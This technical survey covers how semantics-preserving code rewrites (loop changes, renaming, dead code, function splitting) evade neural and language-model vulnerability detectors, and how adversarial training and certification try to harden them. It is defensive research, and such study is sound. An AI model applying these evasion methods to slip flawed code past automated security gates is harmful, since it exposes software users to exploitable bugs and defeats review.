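# Adversarially robust training of neural vulnerability detectors against evasive code rewriting

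## What learned vulnerability detectors do and how rewritten code evades them

A vulnerability detector is a model that labels a piece of source code as vulnerable or not vulnerable. It learns from functions with known security flaws and functions with no known flaws. Older scanners apply rules that experts write by hand, but writing the rules is slow and the rules miss many flaws. *VulDeePecker* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses neural networks that learn which patterns indicate a flaw.

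An attacker can try to get flawed code past a learned vulnerability detector by leaving the flaw in place and changing the text around it. The same program can be written in many ways, and a model that learned from text may respond to how the code is written. An edit that changes a program's text but not its behaviour is called a semantics-preserving rewrite, and evasion occurs when such an edit makes the detector miss a flaw it previously flagged. Experiments since 2021 have found that detectors trained in the ordinary way are easy to evade. Adversarially robust training tries to prevent evasion by training the model on rewritten code, especially the rewrites that currently mislead it.

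### From source code to verdict

Programs are usually too long to analyze whole, so detectors first split them into pieces, most often single functions. *AI-Based Software Vulnerability Detection* (Shimmi, Okhravi and Rahimi, 2025) reviewed 98 papers from 2018 to 2023, of which 59 worked on functions and 23 on snippets or program slices; 91 of the 98 dealt with C or C++. A program slice contains the lines, not necessarily adjacent, that bear on one point in the program. VulDeePecker starts from a call to a library function, traces each of its arguments, and collects the statements that set a value the call uses or decide whether it runs. A slice is short, so a warning about it points close to the flaw, while a function keeps more context. Both can omit a check located in another function.

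The detector then has to convert the code into numbers. The simplest representation is the sequence of tokens, such as names, operators, keywords and constants. A syntax tree records how expressions nest inside statements and statements inside blocks. A graph can add edges for control flow (which statement may run after which) and data flow (where a value goes after the program sets it).

The network uses these numbers to compute a score, usually a probability between 0 and 1, and the detector compares the score with a threshold δ. It labels code "vulnerable" if the score is above δ and "not vulnerable" otherwise. Lowering δ catches more flaws but raises more false alarms. To evade the detector, an attacker only has to lower the score below δ.

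### Families of detectors

The first neural detectors treated code much like a sentence. A recurrent network reads the tokens in order and keeps a running summary. VulDeePecker uses one that reads in both directions, because the argument of a function call can depend on statements before and after it. *SySeVR* (2018) extended this design by adding more syntactic and semantic information to the input, which still consisted of slices. Other detectors from this period used convolutional networks, which slide small filters over neighbouring tokens.

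Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) objected in *Devign* that a flat sequence loses most of what distinguishes code from other text. Their detector turns a function into a graph whose nodes come from the syntax tree and whose edges represent tree structure, control flow, data flow and token order. Each node starts with a vector that encodes its text and type. Over several rounds, every node updates its vector with information from its neighbours, gathered separately for each kind of edge. Convolutional layers then condense all the nodes into a single score. The detector combines these edges because of earlier work with hand-made patterns, in which syntax trees alone were enough to find insecure arguments. Adding control flow also caught resource leaks and some uses of freed memory, and adding data flow caught most other types of vulnerability, but not race conditions or design errors.

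Transformers for code arrived around 2020, according to *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Developers first train such a model, for example CodeBERT or UniXcoder, on a large body of unlabelled code, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on functions labelled vulnerable or not. LineVul is a detector built on CodeBERT in this way. *AVIATOR* (2025) lists the weaknesses of detectors that predate large language models: they rely on superficial token patterns, perform poorly on unfamiliar code, and cut off long functions because their input length is fixed. Attackers who rewrite code hope to exploit the reliance on token patterns.

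Since 2023 large language models have dominated the research. The model, with or without fine-tuning, takes the code and an instruction and generates an answer. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) points out that this answer can include a description of the flaw in ordinary language, whereas earlier detectors returned only a prediction. Comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the words "vulnerable" and "benign" still yields a score. The older families of detectors remain in use. Farmer, Ufuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network*, report that a graph network performs almost on par with large language models a hundred times its size.

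### A flaw that survives its rewriting

The following C function copies a packet into a 16-byte array and adds up the bytes. It never checks whether the packet fits.

```c
int sum_header(const unsigned char *packet, int len)
{
    unsigned char header[16];
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < len; i++) {
        header[i] = packet[i];
        sum += header[i];
    }
    return sum;
}
```

If `len` is 40, the loop writes 24 bytes past the end of `header`, over whatever the program keeps there. Here is the same function with one variable renamed and the `for` loop turned into a `while` loop:

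```c
int sum_header(const unsigned char *packet, int len)
{
    unsigned char block[16];
    int sum = 0;
    int i = 0;
    while (i < len) {
        block[i] = packet[i];
        sum += block[i];
        i++;
    }
    return sum;
}
```

A programmer would call the two versions the same function, but a token-based detector receives different input because `while` has replaced `for` and `block` has replaced `header`. The syntax tree also changes, because the loop node has a different type and the counter has moved out of it. Control flow and data flow stay almost the same, which makes graphs of them attractive as detector input. But a detector like Devign builds its graph on the syntax tree and encodes the text of each node, so its input also changes. Suppose the first version scores 0.8 and the second 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the first version and misses the second.

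The rewrite counts as an attack only if the new program still compiles, behaves as before, and keeps the flaw. The third condition is needed because the C standard does not define what happens when a program writes past the end of an array, so "behaves as before" covers only runs without such a write. Enlarging `header` to 4,096 bytes would leave those runs unchanged, but it would also fix the bug for packets up to that size, so evading the detector this way would not count as an attack.

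Studies differ in how thoroughly they check these conditions. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*, used a transformation tool designed to preserve behaviour, then had experts spend about 105 hours examining 200 rewritten programs for the original flaw. Rath, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *NATGVD*, compiled all the files they had generated from one dataset and read 100 of them by hand. Their tool also skips unsafe rewrites. For example, it doesn't swap the two sides of `f() < x`, because calling `f` might change `x`. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, checked syntax on 5,000 functions and compilation on the 1,434 that could be compiled on their own. They do not claim formal equivalence at run time. About 9% of the renamed functions in that subset failed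 to compile, so some evasions by renaming may not be usable attacks. Adding comments or branches that never run carries less of this risk.

Some researchers also require that the rewritten code not look suspicious. Li and colleagues rule out obfuscated code because users may refuse it from a stranger, and Rath and colleagues avoid dead code because a reviewer would notice it. Sun and colleagues allow both comments and dead branches because, in their scenario, an automatic gate accepts or rejects code without human review.

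### What the attacker knows

How an attacker can search for a rewrite that evades the detector depends on what they know about it. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each small change to the text would move the score, then follow the most promising changes. This can take a lot of computing time. Sun and colleagues estimate that optimising a single kind of edit against a model with 32 billion parameters would take about 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

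An attacker who sees only the detector's scores can still make steady progress by keeping any edit that lowers the score, for example from 0.8 to 0.7, and building on it. With only the verdict, the attacker can't tell whether a failed edit brought the code closer to evading detection. Rath and colleagues assume the attacker sees only the verdict. They have in mind public repositories where anyone may propose a change and try again after a rejection.

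An attacker with no access to the target model can prepare rewrites against a substitute model and hope they transfer to the target. Sun and colleagues test commercial models this way, using text optimised on a smaller open model.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence, or can query it, and chooses rewrites to defeat it. Many experiments use a weaker attack. Li and colleagues, for instance, applied each of eight transformations (kinds of rewrite, such as splitting a function in two) to every program, regardless of the detector's response. A fixed list like this is easier for a detector to withstand than an attacker who keeps searching for rewrites that work.

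### Counting misses

In a hypothetical example, a detector examines 1,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable. An attacker then rewrites the vulnerable functions and submits them again.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, original text | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Vulnerable, rewritten | 52 | 48 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The false-negative rate is the share of vulnerable samples that the detector misses: 20% before the rewriting, 48% after it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless samples that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. F1 combines precision (how many of the flagged functions are vulnerable, 80 of 125) with recall (how many of the vulnerable functions the detector flags, 80 of 100) in a harmonic mean. In counts,

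F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives),

which gives 160/225, or 0.71, on the original text and 104/197, or 0.53, after the attack.

Calculating the evasion rate requires knowing what happened to each function, not just the totals. Suppose that after rewriting, the detector misses 32 of the 80 functions it had flagged and happens to flag 4 of the 20 it had missed. The evasion rate is 32/80, or 40%. Some papers call it attack success rate.

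The denominator should include only the 80 flaws the detector caught before the attack, because the other 20 already passed without rewriting. Dividing by all 100 would give 32% and understate the evasion rate, and the error grows as the detector catches fewer flaws. If a detector caught 10 flaws in 100 and missed all 10 after rewriting, this method would give a rate of 10%, when the true evasion rate is 100%. Counting all 48 misses after the attack would overstate the rate, since the detector had already missed 16 of them before the attack.

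A low evasion rate does not by itself show that a detector is good, because a detector that flags everything has an evasion rate of zero. The rate also depends on how many rewrites the attacker may try on each function, since only one has to succeed. Sun and colleagues therefore also report complete resistance, the share of correctly flagged flaws that stay flagged under every attack tested.

False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than in this table, where one function in ten is vulnerable. If the proportion were one in a thousand, the same detector would find 80 vulnerable functions in 100,000 and raise 4,995 false alarms. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues for this reason that neither accuracy nor F1 shows whether a detector is usable. It proposes setting the threshold so that the false-positive rate stays below a fixed limit,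 such as 0.5%, and reporting the false-negative rate at that threshold.

### Datasets and their labels

All of these numbers depend on knowing which functions are vulnerable. Much of the data draws on two collections kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) catalogues publicly reported flaws and often links to the repair, but an entry alone does not establish which function was at fault. The Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD) holds mostly artificial programs with known flaws, so its labels are reliable but its code is unlike real software. Zhou and colleagues complain that some artificial examples even contain the words "good" or "bad". A model could learn to look for those words, and renaming would then defeat it.

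The larger datasets come from real projects, and most take their labels from repairs. A script finds a commit (a recorded change to the code) that fixed a vulnerability, then labels the earlier versions of the functions that commit changed as vulnerable. Devign contains about 27,000 C functions from two projects. Its commits were sorted by hand, but its functions were still labelled by whether a commit had changed them. Big-Vul applies the method automatically to 348 projects, so it also labels functions as vulnerable when a repair commit changed them for unrelated reasons. DiverseVul does the same on a larger scale, with 18,945 functions labelled vulnerable. Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul from such earlier sets, keeping 6,968 vulnerable functions under stricter rules, for example that the function was the only one the repair changed. Some of its labels are still wrong.

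Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary between audits. *DiverseVul* (2023) reports a manual check of 50 functions from its own dataset and 50 from a pool of Big-Vul and two other datasets, so its figure for Big-Vul is based on only some of those 50. Ding and colleagues reused these figures and sampled 50 functions from each additional dataset, including Devign and PrimeVul. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) did their own manual check in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, and *Direction for Detection* (2024) gives the figures from that check by dataset. A third audit, by Risse and colleagues, covered 100 functions from each of three datasets, according to *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026).

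| Share of "vulnerable" labels judged correct | *DiverseVul* / Ding and colleagues | Croft and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 24% | 80% | 47% |
| Big-Vul | 25% | 55% | 39% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | not examined | 65% |
| PrimeVul | 86–92% | not examined | not examined |

The gap for Devign arises at least partly because the two studies used different criteria for a correct label. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the function was relevant to the reported flaw, while Ding and colleagues required the flaw to be in the function itself. The stricter criterion is the right one for a detector that processes one function at a time. PrimeVul's figure comes from the team that built the dataset.

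Zhang and Chen had AI agents try to trigger the flaw in all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in Big-Vul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, rather than only a sample. They confirmed 57.2% of the labels, corrected 19.0%, and left most of the rest undecided. These results are not final, because agreement with independent manual labels was only modest (a Cohen's kappa of 0.36 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement). *Beyond the Diff* (2026) presents a newer dataset of about 503,000 functions with labels graded by confidence, and acknowledges that this grading reduces the noise without removing it.

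Wrong labels distort the evasion rate. If a function labeled "vulnerable" has no flaw, a rewrite that changes the detector's prediction to "not vulnerable" counts as a successful attack, even though the new prediction is correct. If the prediction stays "vulnerable", a false positive is counted as robustness.

Duplicate functions can also distort the results of attack experiments. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in Big-Vul had exact copies in the training set. A model can label such a function correctly by memorising its copy, which raises its score on the original code, and a rewrite may break the match. Part of the drop in score under attack on Big-Vul could therefore come from losing these matches rather than from a failure of anything the model had learned about flaws.

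## What robust training asks a detector to learn

Training adjusts a detector's weights until its scores agree with the labels as closely as possible. Robust training aims for the same agreement on every permitted rewrite of each function. Nobody can check all of those rewrites, so robust training methods differ mainly in how they pick the few used in training.

### The ordinary objective and the robust one

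Ordinary training tries to solve this problem:

```
minimise over θ:   E [ L( f(x; θ), y ) ]
```

Here x is the source code of a function and y is its label, 1 for vulnerable and 0 for not vulnerable. θ stands for the model's weights, and f(x; θ) is the model's score for x. The loss L measures how far the score is from the label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. With this loss, a vulnerable function that scores 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, and one that scores 0.4 has a loss of 0.92. E is the average over the code that the detector will be run on, and the training set has to stand in for that code.

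The robust objective puts a maximum inside the average:

```
minimise over θ:   E [ max over x′ in R(x, k) of L( f(x′; θ), y ) ]
```

R(x, k) contains x and every program that at most k permitted transformations can produce from it. Suppose the `sum_header` function scores 0.8 as written and 0.4 in its worst permitted rewrite. Ordinary training uses a loss of 0.22 for this function, while robust training uses 0.92 and changes the weights to reduce it. Robust training alternates between finding the worst rewrite for the current weights and updating the weights on it, since each update may make a different rewrite the worst.

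The min-max form came from work on images. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and Wang, 2020) applied it to programs and called the attacker a k-adversary, where k is the number of transformations allowed. Its models predicted method names, so a transformation only had to preserve what the code did. For a vulnerability detector, a transformation must also preserve the flaw, or the label y would be wrong for x′.

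### Why training only estimates the maximum

If five transformations can each apply at four places in a function, there are 20 choices at every step and 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 sequences of three. Some sequences produce the same program, but the count also treats renaming a variable as a single choice, although there are thousands of possible new names. For a training set the size of Devign, about 27,000 functions, trying every sequence would take 216 million model evaluations per pass over the data, and the results would go out of date as the weights changed.

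*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019), an early attack paper, rejected exhaustive search for this reason, even though it used only two kinds of edit, renaming variables and adding dead code. Ramakrishnan and colleagues likewise warn that the number of possible rewrites can make training impractically slow even when k is small.

A search that tries only some of the possible rewrites can miss the one with the highest loss. The training loss can therefore underestimate the true maximum, and it can fall to almost nothing while an untried rewrite still evades the detector.

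### Ways of picking a bad rewrite

Data augmentation, the method that needs the least computation, adds randomly rewritten copies of functions to the training set. This lowers the average loss over rewrites rather than the largest loss. If 8 of the 8,000 sequences evade the detector, ten random copies of the function have about a 1% chance of including any of the eight, but an attacker who keeps trying will find them. Augmentation is often mislabeled as adversarial training. The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes "adversarial training through data augmentation", in which developers add automatically obfuscated samples. This is plain augmentation unless developers use the current model's errors to choose the samples. The survey also warns that poorly chosen transformations can make a model worse on ordinary code and leave it open to new attacks.

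Choosing training samples that the model gets wrong seems to matter for robustness. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) reports on an experiment that compared five training schemes, from simple mixing to the full min-max loop. The key factor in robustness was training on samples that fooled the model, rather than samples that were merely perturbed. The tasks were summarising code and identifying its author, so this is indirect evidence for vulnerability detectors.

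A greedy search can find such samples using the model's scores. At each step, it tries all 20 edits and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Three steps take 60 evaluations, instead of the 8,000 needed to try every sequence of three edits. However, the search misses sequences whose first edit has no effect alone but makes the next one work.

Whoever trains the model also has its weights, and can use gradients. The model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers. If e is the embedding of the present variable name and e′ that of a candidate, the loss after renaming is roughly

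```
L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · ∇L(e)
```

where ∇L(e), the gradient, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. One calculation ranks every candidate name. The estimate is reliable only close to e, though, and embeddings of different names can be far apart. There is also no such derivative for turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore combine the two methods: they search over sequences of transformations that leave blanks in the program, such as a name still to be chosen, and fill the blanks by gradient. Even so, they kept to one transformation per program in training, according to Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*. An attacker has no reason to stop at one.

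### Perturbing the numbers instead of the code

SPACE, a method by Li, Wu and Zhao, perturbs the embeddings directly instead of searching through programs. It looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most while its overall size stays below a limit ε. It takes a few steps along the gradient and moves δ back inside the limit whenever a step goes beyond it. To keep the result closer to code, SPACE perturbs only identifiers and gives every occurrence of an identifier the same perturbation. It leaves keywords unchanged because a small change to one could represent a different program with a different label.

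This is fast, but training may never include anything that a programmer could write. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with `header` at (0.2, 0.7) and `block` at (0.9, 0.1). With an ε of 0.1, training would cover a circle of radius 0.1 around `header`. That circle may contain no other name, and `block` is about nine times that distance away. No ε is large enough to cover the loop change, because it alters the number and order of tokens, and adding numbers to the embeddings of existing tokens can't do that.

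Li, Wu and Zhao measured accuracy on unmodified code, using a dataset that they call Defects4J but credit to the Devign paper:

| Accuracy on unmodified code (%) | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.08 | 64.06 |
| Data augmentation | 63.25 | 63.47 |
| Worst-case perturbation of all tokens | 64.85 | 64.45 |
| Random perturbation of identifiers | 64.57 | 65.08 |
| Worst-case perturbation of identifiers (SPACE) | 66.01 | 66.12 |

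Random noise on identifiers produces about half or more of the gain in clean accuracy. Higher clean accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to withstand worst-case rewrites. Only attacking the model can test that.

Later tests suggest that some of the protection carries over to real programs. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, ran three existing attacks on a CodeBERT defect detector. Two of the attacks rename identifiers and one targets the code's structure. On average, 42.4% of the attacks succeeded against the ordinary model and 27.3% against SPACE. Only 21.8% succeeded against RoPGen, which trains on actual changes of coding style, but it needed about 39 hours of preparation, compared with 37 minutes for SPACE. These rates count any wrong verdict, so they are not quite evasion rates, but they suggest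 that working with embeddings instead of actual code changes gives up some robustness in exchange for much shorter preparation.

### EDAT-MTL: adversarial training without an attack test

*Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method of this kind, EDAT-MTL, for naming the type of a vulnerability and finding the lines that contain it. The adversarial part, EDAT, adds random noise to the embeddings of identifiers, with more noise on those the model attends to most, then adjusts the noise in three gradient steps to raise the loss. MTL stands for multi-task learning, in which the two tasks share one model.

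EDAT adds noise to the embeddings of identifiers and leaves the program text unchanged, so the syntax tree and dependency graph stay the same too. According to the paper, EDAT checks each perturbation against both to make sure that "renamed variables" leave control flow and data flow intact. But EDAT doesn't rename any variables, so a dependency check would have nothing to reject, and the published algorithm contains no step for one. The syntax tree can still help to decide which identifiers receive noise. The model learns to tolerate small shifts in how it represents names.

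EDAT raised the F1 score for vulnerability type from 0.60 to 0.73 on CodeBERT, from 0.63 to 0.74 on GraphCodeBERT and from 0.64 to 0.75 on CodeT5, another pretrained code model. Line-level detection also improved. On CodeBERT, a reviewer following the model's ranking would read 2.8 harmless lines before the first vulnerable one, down from 6.2. These gains are large for such small perturbations, and the paper describes its settings inconsistently. For CodeT5, it reports the same F1 of 0.7476 with ε at 0.02 in one place and at 0.03 in another.

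All the scores are for unmodified functions from Big-Vul, which has many doubtful labels and duplicates. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models have become more resilient to obfuscated code, but no experiment tests them on any. Neither of the two tasks is to decide whether a function is vulnerable, which is the decision an attacker wants to reverse. EDAT-MTL is evidence that adversarial noise can act as a useful regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, but it has no results on evasion.

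### Large edits that change nothing and small edits that change everything

Robust training for images rests on a convenient fact: a change too small to see doesn't turn a cat into a dog. The trainer can require one label for all images within a short distance of the original. Vulnerabilities break this rule. Adding one line at the top of `sum_header`'s body, before the loop, removes the flaw:

```c
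    if (len > 16) return -1;
```

The harmless rewrite of the same function changed four lines and added two. By any ordinary count of edited text, the patched version is closer to the original than the rewrite is. A detector trained to give the same verdict to everything at least as close to the original as the rewrite would therefore have to flag the patched version too, even though the vulnerability is gone.

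This is why R(x, k) needs a list of permitted kinds of edit rather than a distance. Perturbations to embeddings need similar limits. SPACE leaves keywords alone but perturbs function names, and in C a function's name can decide whether code is safe. For example, `strcpy` copies a string of any length, while `strncpy` copies at most a given number of characters. If the perturbations include calls to library functions, training may teach the model to ignore a difference it needs.

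Under every permitted rewrite, a robust detector must score a vulnerable function above the threshold and its patched version below it. One way to train for this is to include both versions, with opposite labels, and train on the permitted rewrite of each that maximizes the loss. The model then has to respond to the missing check, however the rest of the function looks, because a model that ignored all small edits would misclassify one of the two versions.

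Wrong labels do more harm in robust training than in ordinary training. When a harmless function is labeled "vulnerable", the robust objective trains the model to flag every rewrite of it too.

### The detector that flags everything

A detector that flags every function has an evasion rate of zero and complete resistance of 100%. But its false-positive rate is also 100%, so nobody could use it. It would still reach an F1 score of 0.67 on a test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless functions.

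Robust training can make a detector flag more code without teaching it anything new about flaws. Suppose that hardening a detector adds 0.2 to every score. A vulnerable function that used to fall from 0.8 to 0.4 after rewriting now falls from 1.0 to 0.6 and stays flagged at a threshold of 0.5. A harmless function that used to score 0.35 now scores 0.55 and raises a false alarm. The evasion rate has improved, but lowering the original detector's threshold to 0.3 would have had the same effect without any training. A fair comparison therefore requires setting both detectors' thresholds to give the same false-positive rate before attacking them.

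The robust objective penalises such a shift if the average includes harmless functions and their rewrites. If the trainer rewrites only the vulnerable functions, the model may learn to treat odd names and dead branches as signs of a vulnerability. It would then pass an attack test made up of rewritten vulnerable code, but it would also flag harmless code that looks similar.

Published tests differ in whether they would expose a detector that flags everything. *HogVul* (2026), an attack study, includes an experiment that uses only confirmed vulnerable samples and reports the false-negative rate. This is suitable for measuring an attack on an existing detector, but as a test of a defence it would give the always-flag detector a perfect score. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) tests language models on pairs of vulnerable and secure code and reports accuracy separately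 for each half, so the same detector would score 100% on the vulnerable half and 0% on the secure half. Wu and colleagues compared six large language models and one smaller transformer and found little correlation between clean accuracy and robustness, so clean performance can't replace an attack test either.

### What a certificate would prove

A failed attack shows only that one attacker, with one method and a limited number of tries, did not succeed. Adversarial training also has limits. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls it the most effective empirical way to get robust classifiers, but notes that it typically gives no guarantee beyond the training samples. A robustness certificate is a proof that a detector's verdict on a particular input x stays the same for every x′ in a stated set around x. For a flagged function, it would mean that no rewrite in the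 set can evade the detector, including rewrites nobody has thought of.

Most certificates for large networks use randomized smoothing. The system makes many noisy copies of the input, classifies each one and takes the majority verdict. For images with Gaussian noise, *Position* (2025) gives the certified radius, the distance within which no change can alter the majority, as

```
r = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]
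```

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote and p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Programs have no comparable distance, so a certificate for code has to count something else.

Han and colleagues count changed identifiers and claim the first robustness certificate for neural models of code, including defect detectors. Their method, ENBECOME, needs no retraining. It makes 100 copies of a function, each with characters inserted, replaced or deleted in a random 90% of the identifiers, and takes a vote among the detector's predictions for those copies.

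The proof treats the picked names as completely hidden. Suppose a function has h identifiers, of which v stay visible in each copy, and an attacker has renamed r of them. If all r happen to be hidden, the copy made from the attacked program is identical to one made from the original, so the detector must give both the same verdict. The probability that at least one renamed identifier stays visible is

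```
β = 1 − C(h − r, v) / C(h, v)
```

where C(n, v) is the number of ways to choose v things out of n. The attack can shift the vote by at most β. Take a function with ten identifiers, one of them visible in each copy, so that β is r/10. If all 100 copies come back "vulnerable", the true share of "vulnerable" votes is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence. Renaming four identifiers can lower it to 0.533, still a majority. Renaming five could lower it to 0.433, so the certificate stops at four.

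On defect detection, the average certified radius was 1.63 identifiers, and functions had 6.55 identifiers on average. Accuracy was about 62% with or without the defence. With the defence, the success rate of the three attacks fell from 42.4% to 9.7%. This drop was measured directly, so it does not depend on the proof being correct.

The proof does not fit the method. ENBECOME edits characters in the names it picks instead of hiding them, so `header` might become `heqder` and `block` might become `blocc`. A copy of the attacked program therefore still differs from a copy of the original, and the step of the proof that relies on the two being identical fails. Replacing each picked name with a fixed placeholder would repair that step, but the accuracy and the radius would need measuring again. The published bound also multiplies β by the vote share, which assumes that a correct verdict and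 a visible renamed identifier are independent events. Subtracting β in full, as in the example above, avoids that assumption and makes little difference when the vote is nearly unanimous.

Even a sound version would guarantee little against a hostile author. It would cover renaming but not loops, dead code, comments or split functions. A radius of one or two identifiers would not stop an attacker, who can rename all seven as easily as one. The same problem arises in malware detection, where *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a detector with 91% certified accuracy for edits of up to 128 bytes, and notes that many attackers make larger edits. Voting without a valid proof can also help little. When Sun and colleagues decided the verdict by a vote over five copies, each with up to two random renamings, the gains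 against optimised edits were only marginal.

The average radius is a weak summary, as the title of *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) says. An average of 1.63 could mean that a third of the functions have a radius of about five and the rest have none. A stable detector can also score well even if it can't tell vulnerable code from safe code. StarCoder, a code language model that Han and colleagues tested with ENBECOME, reached an average radius of 1.74 with 49% accuracy on a two-way choice. The always-flag detector would score even higher, because its vote on every vulnerable function would be unanimous, which gives the largest radius the formula allows.

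## Attack experiments on detectors trained in the ordinary way

Evidence that ordinarily trained detectors can be evaded dates back to 2021, when Li and colleagues attacked four of them. They collected 6,803 C programs, each vulnerable or patched, from the NVD and SARD. The programs contained 6,865 vulnerable functions and 10,843 harmless ones. They trained the detectors on a random 80% of the programs and rewrote the rest with eight transformations from Tigress, a tool that changes C source code while preserving its behaviour.

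### Transforming whole programs

One of the four detectors, SySeVR, took program slices as input. The other three took whole functions, two as sequences of tokens and one as paths through the syntax tree.

| Detector | False-negative rate, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SySeVR (slices, recurrent network) | 9.9% → 68.1% | 7.0% → 19.9% |
| Functions, convolutional network | 18.8% → 49.9% | 10.5% → 41.6% |
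| Functions, recurrent network | 12.0% → 46.3% | 7.3% → 38.7% |
| Functions, recurrent network on syntax tree | 12.4% → 45.9% | 7.3% → 37.7% |

The "after" figures understate how much rewriting hurts detection, because they pool the rewritten programs with the originals. On the rewritten programs alone, SySeVR missed an average of 74.8% of the flaws across the eight transformations. If the original and rewritten programs contain the same flaws, SySeVR must have missed at least 72% of the flaws it had flagged before the rewriting.

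SySeVR missed more flaws than the detectors that read whole functions, and Li and colleagues speculate that the cause is the size of the input. A slice holds only a few statements, so changing the vulnerable lines changes much of what the network reads, while the same change affects a smaller share of a whole function. They did not test this. After the rewriting, the function-level detectors also flagged about twice as much harmless code as SySeVR did, and a detector that flags more of everything will miss fewer flaws. Some of the gap may instead come from where the scores fell relative to the threshold.

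All four detectors did worse than random guessing after SplitTop, a transformation that splits a function in two. Each flagged a larger share of the harmless code than of the vulnerable code. The convolutional network flagged 58% of harmless examples and 42% of vulnerable ones.

SplitTop edits code heavily. Besides splitting one function with an integer overflow in two, it turned `for` loops into `while` loops, arrays into pointers and macro names into plain numbers. It named one of the new functions `_1_ff_j2k_dwt_init_ff_j2k_dwt_init_split_1`. Li and colleagues don't class this as obfuscation, but a human reviewer would probably ask about it. Experts spent 105 hours on 200 programs, or about half an hour on each, and confirmed that the original vulnerabilities were still there.

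A second test used flaws reported from 2017 to 2019 in the real programs FFmpeg, Wireshark and OpenSSL. The detectors had learned only from flaws reported before 2017. Once the code was rewritten, 19 flaws evaded SySeVR, and between 8 and 12 evaded each of the other three. These counts are not directly comparable, because SySeVR had found more flaws to begin with. Each of the 19 evaded SySeVR under at least two of the eight transformations and at most six. An attacker who could try all eight would therefore do better than one who had to pick a single transformation in advance.

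These networks are now obsolete, but the weakness persists in newer systems. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that natural-looking rewriting reduced the best AI agent's success rate from 63.3% to 36.8%. This result belongs with those for language-model detectors, which are discussed later.

### Natural edits and program graphs

Tigress output is conspicuous, so Rath and colleagues restricted their attack, NatGVD, to edits that a programmer might make anyway. There are six kinds:

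- turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or the reverse
- negating an `if` condition and swapping its branches
- splitting a condition that contains "and" or "or"
- swapping the two sides of a comparison
- breaking a long assignment into steps
- writing `k = k + 3` for `k += 3`

The experiments started from vulnerable functions that each detector had flagged correctly and generated many rewritten versions of each function. A function counted as evading a detector if the detector failed to flag at least one version. Three of the detectors, Devign, ReVeal and ReGVD, were graph networks. UniXcoder is a transformer that learned from syntax trees during pretraining, and LineVul uses only the text of the code.

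| Detector | Dataset | Evasion, one edit | Evasion, all edits and combinations tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | Devign | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| ReVeal | Devign | 39.3% | 53.0% |
| ReGVD | Devign | 27.7% | 36.0% |
| UniXcoder | Big-Vul | 7.3% | 13.5% |
| LineVul | Big-Vul | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Rath and colleagues attribute the pattern to changes in the graphs. Splitting the assignment `val = ((cbp >> (5 - i)) & 1)` into steps produces four statements with three temporary variables, which adds nodes between `cbp` and `val`. Those two nodes then receive different information from their neighbours, and after a few rounds of exchange the difference spreads through the function's graph. Renaming a variable leaves these connections in place. NatGVD changed the average number of connections per node by 10.9%, while three earlier attacks that replace identifiers changed it by at most 0.004%.

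The results for single types of edit only partly support this explanation. Swapping the sides of a comparison doesn't change control flow or data flow, so it should have little effect. It evaded Devign only 1.9% of the time, but it evaded ReVeal 46.6% of the time, nearly as often as splitting a condition. Breaking up assignments, which adds nodes to the data flow, was the least effective single edit against ReVeal. ReVeal seems vulnerable to almost any edit, rather than to changes in the graph specifically.

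The experiment also can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training data, because all three graph networks learned from Devign and both transformers from Big-Vul. Detectors trained on Devign tend to be weak even without an attack. ReGVD's clean accuracy is about 59%, and a detector that is wrong this often may have many scores close to the threshold, where a small change can flip the prediction. Some functions labelled vulnerable in Devign also have no flaw. The manual check of 100 rewritten files didn't verify the labels, since it only compared the files' behaviour with that of the originals.

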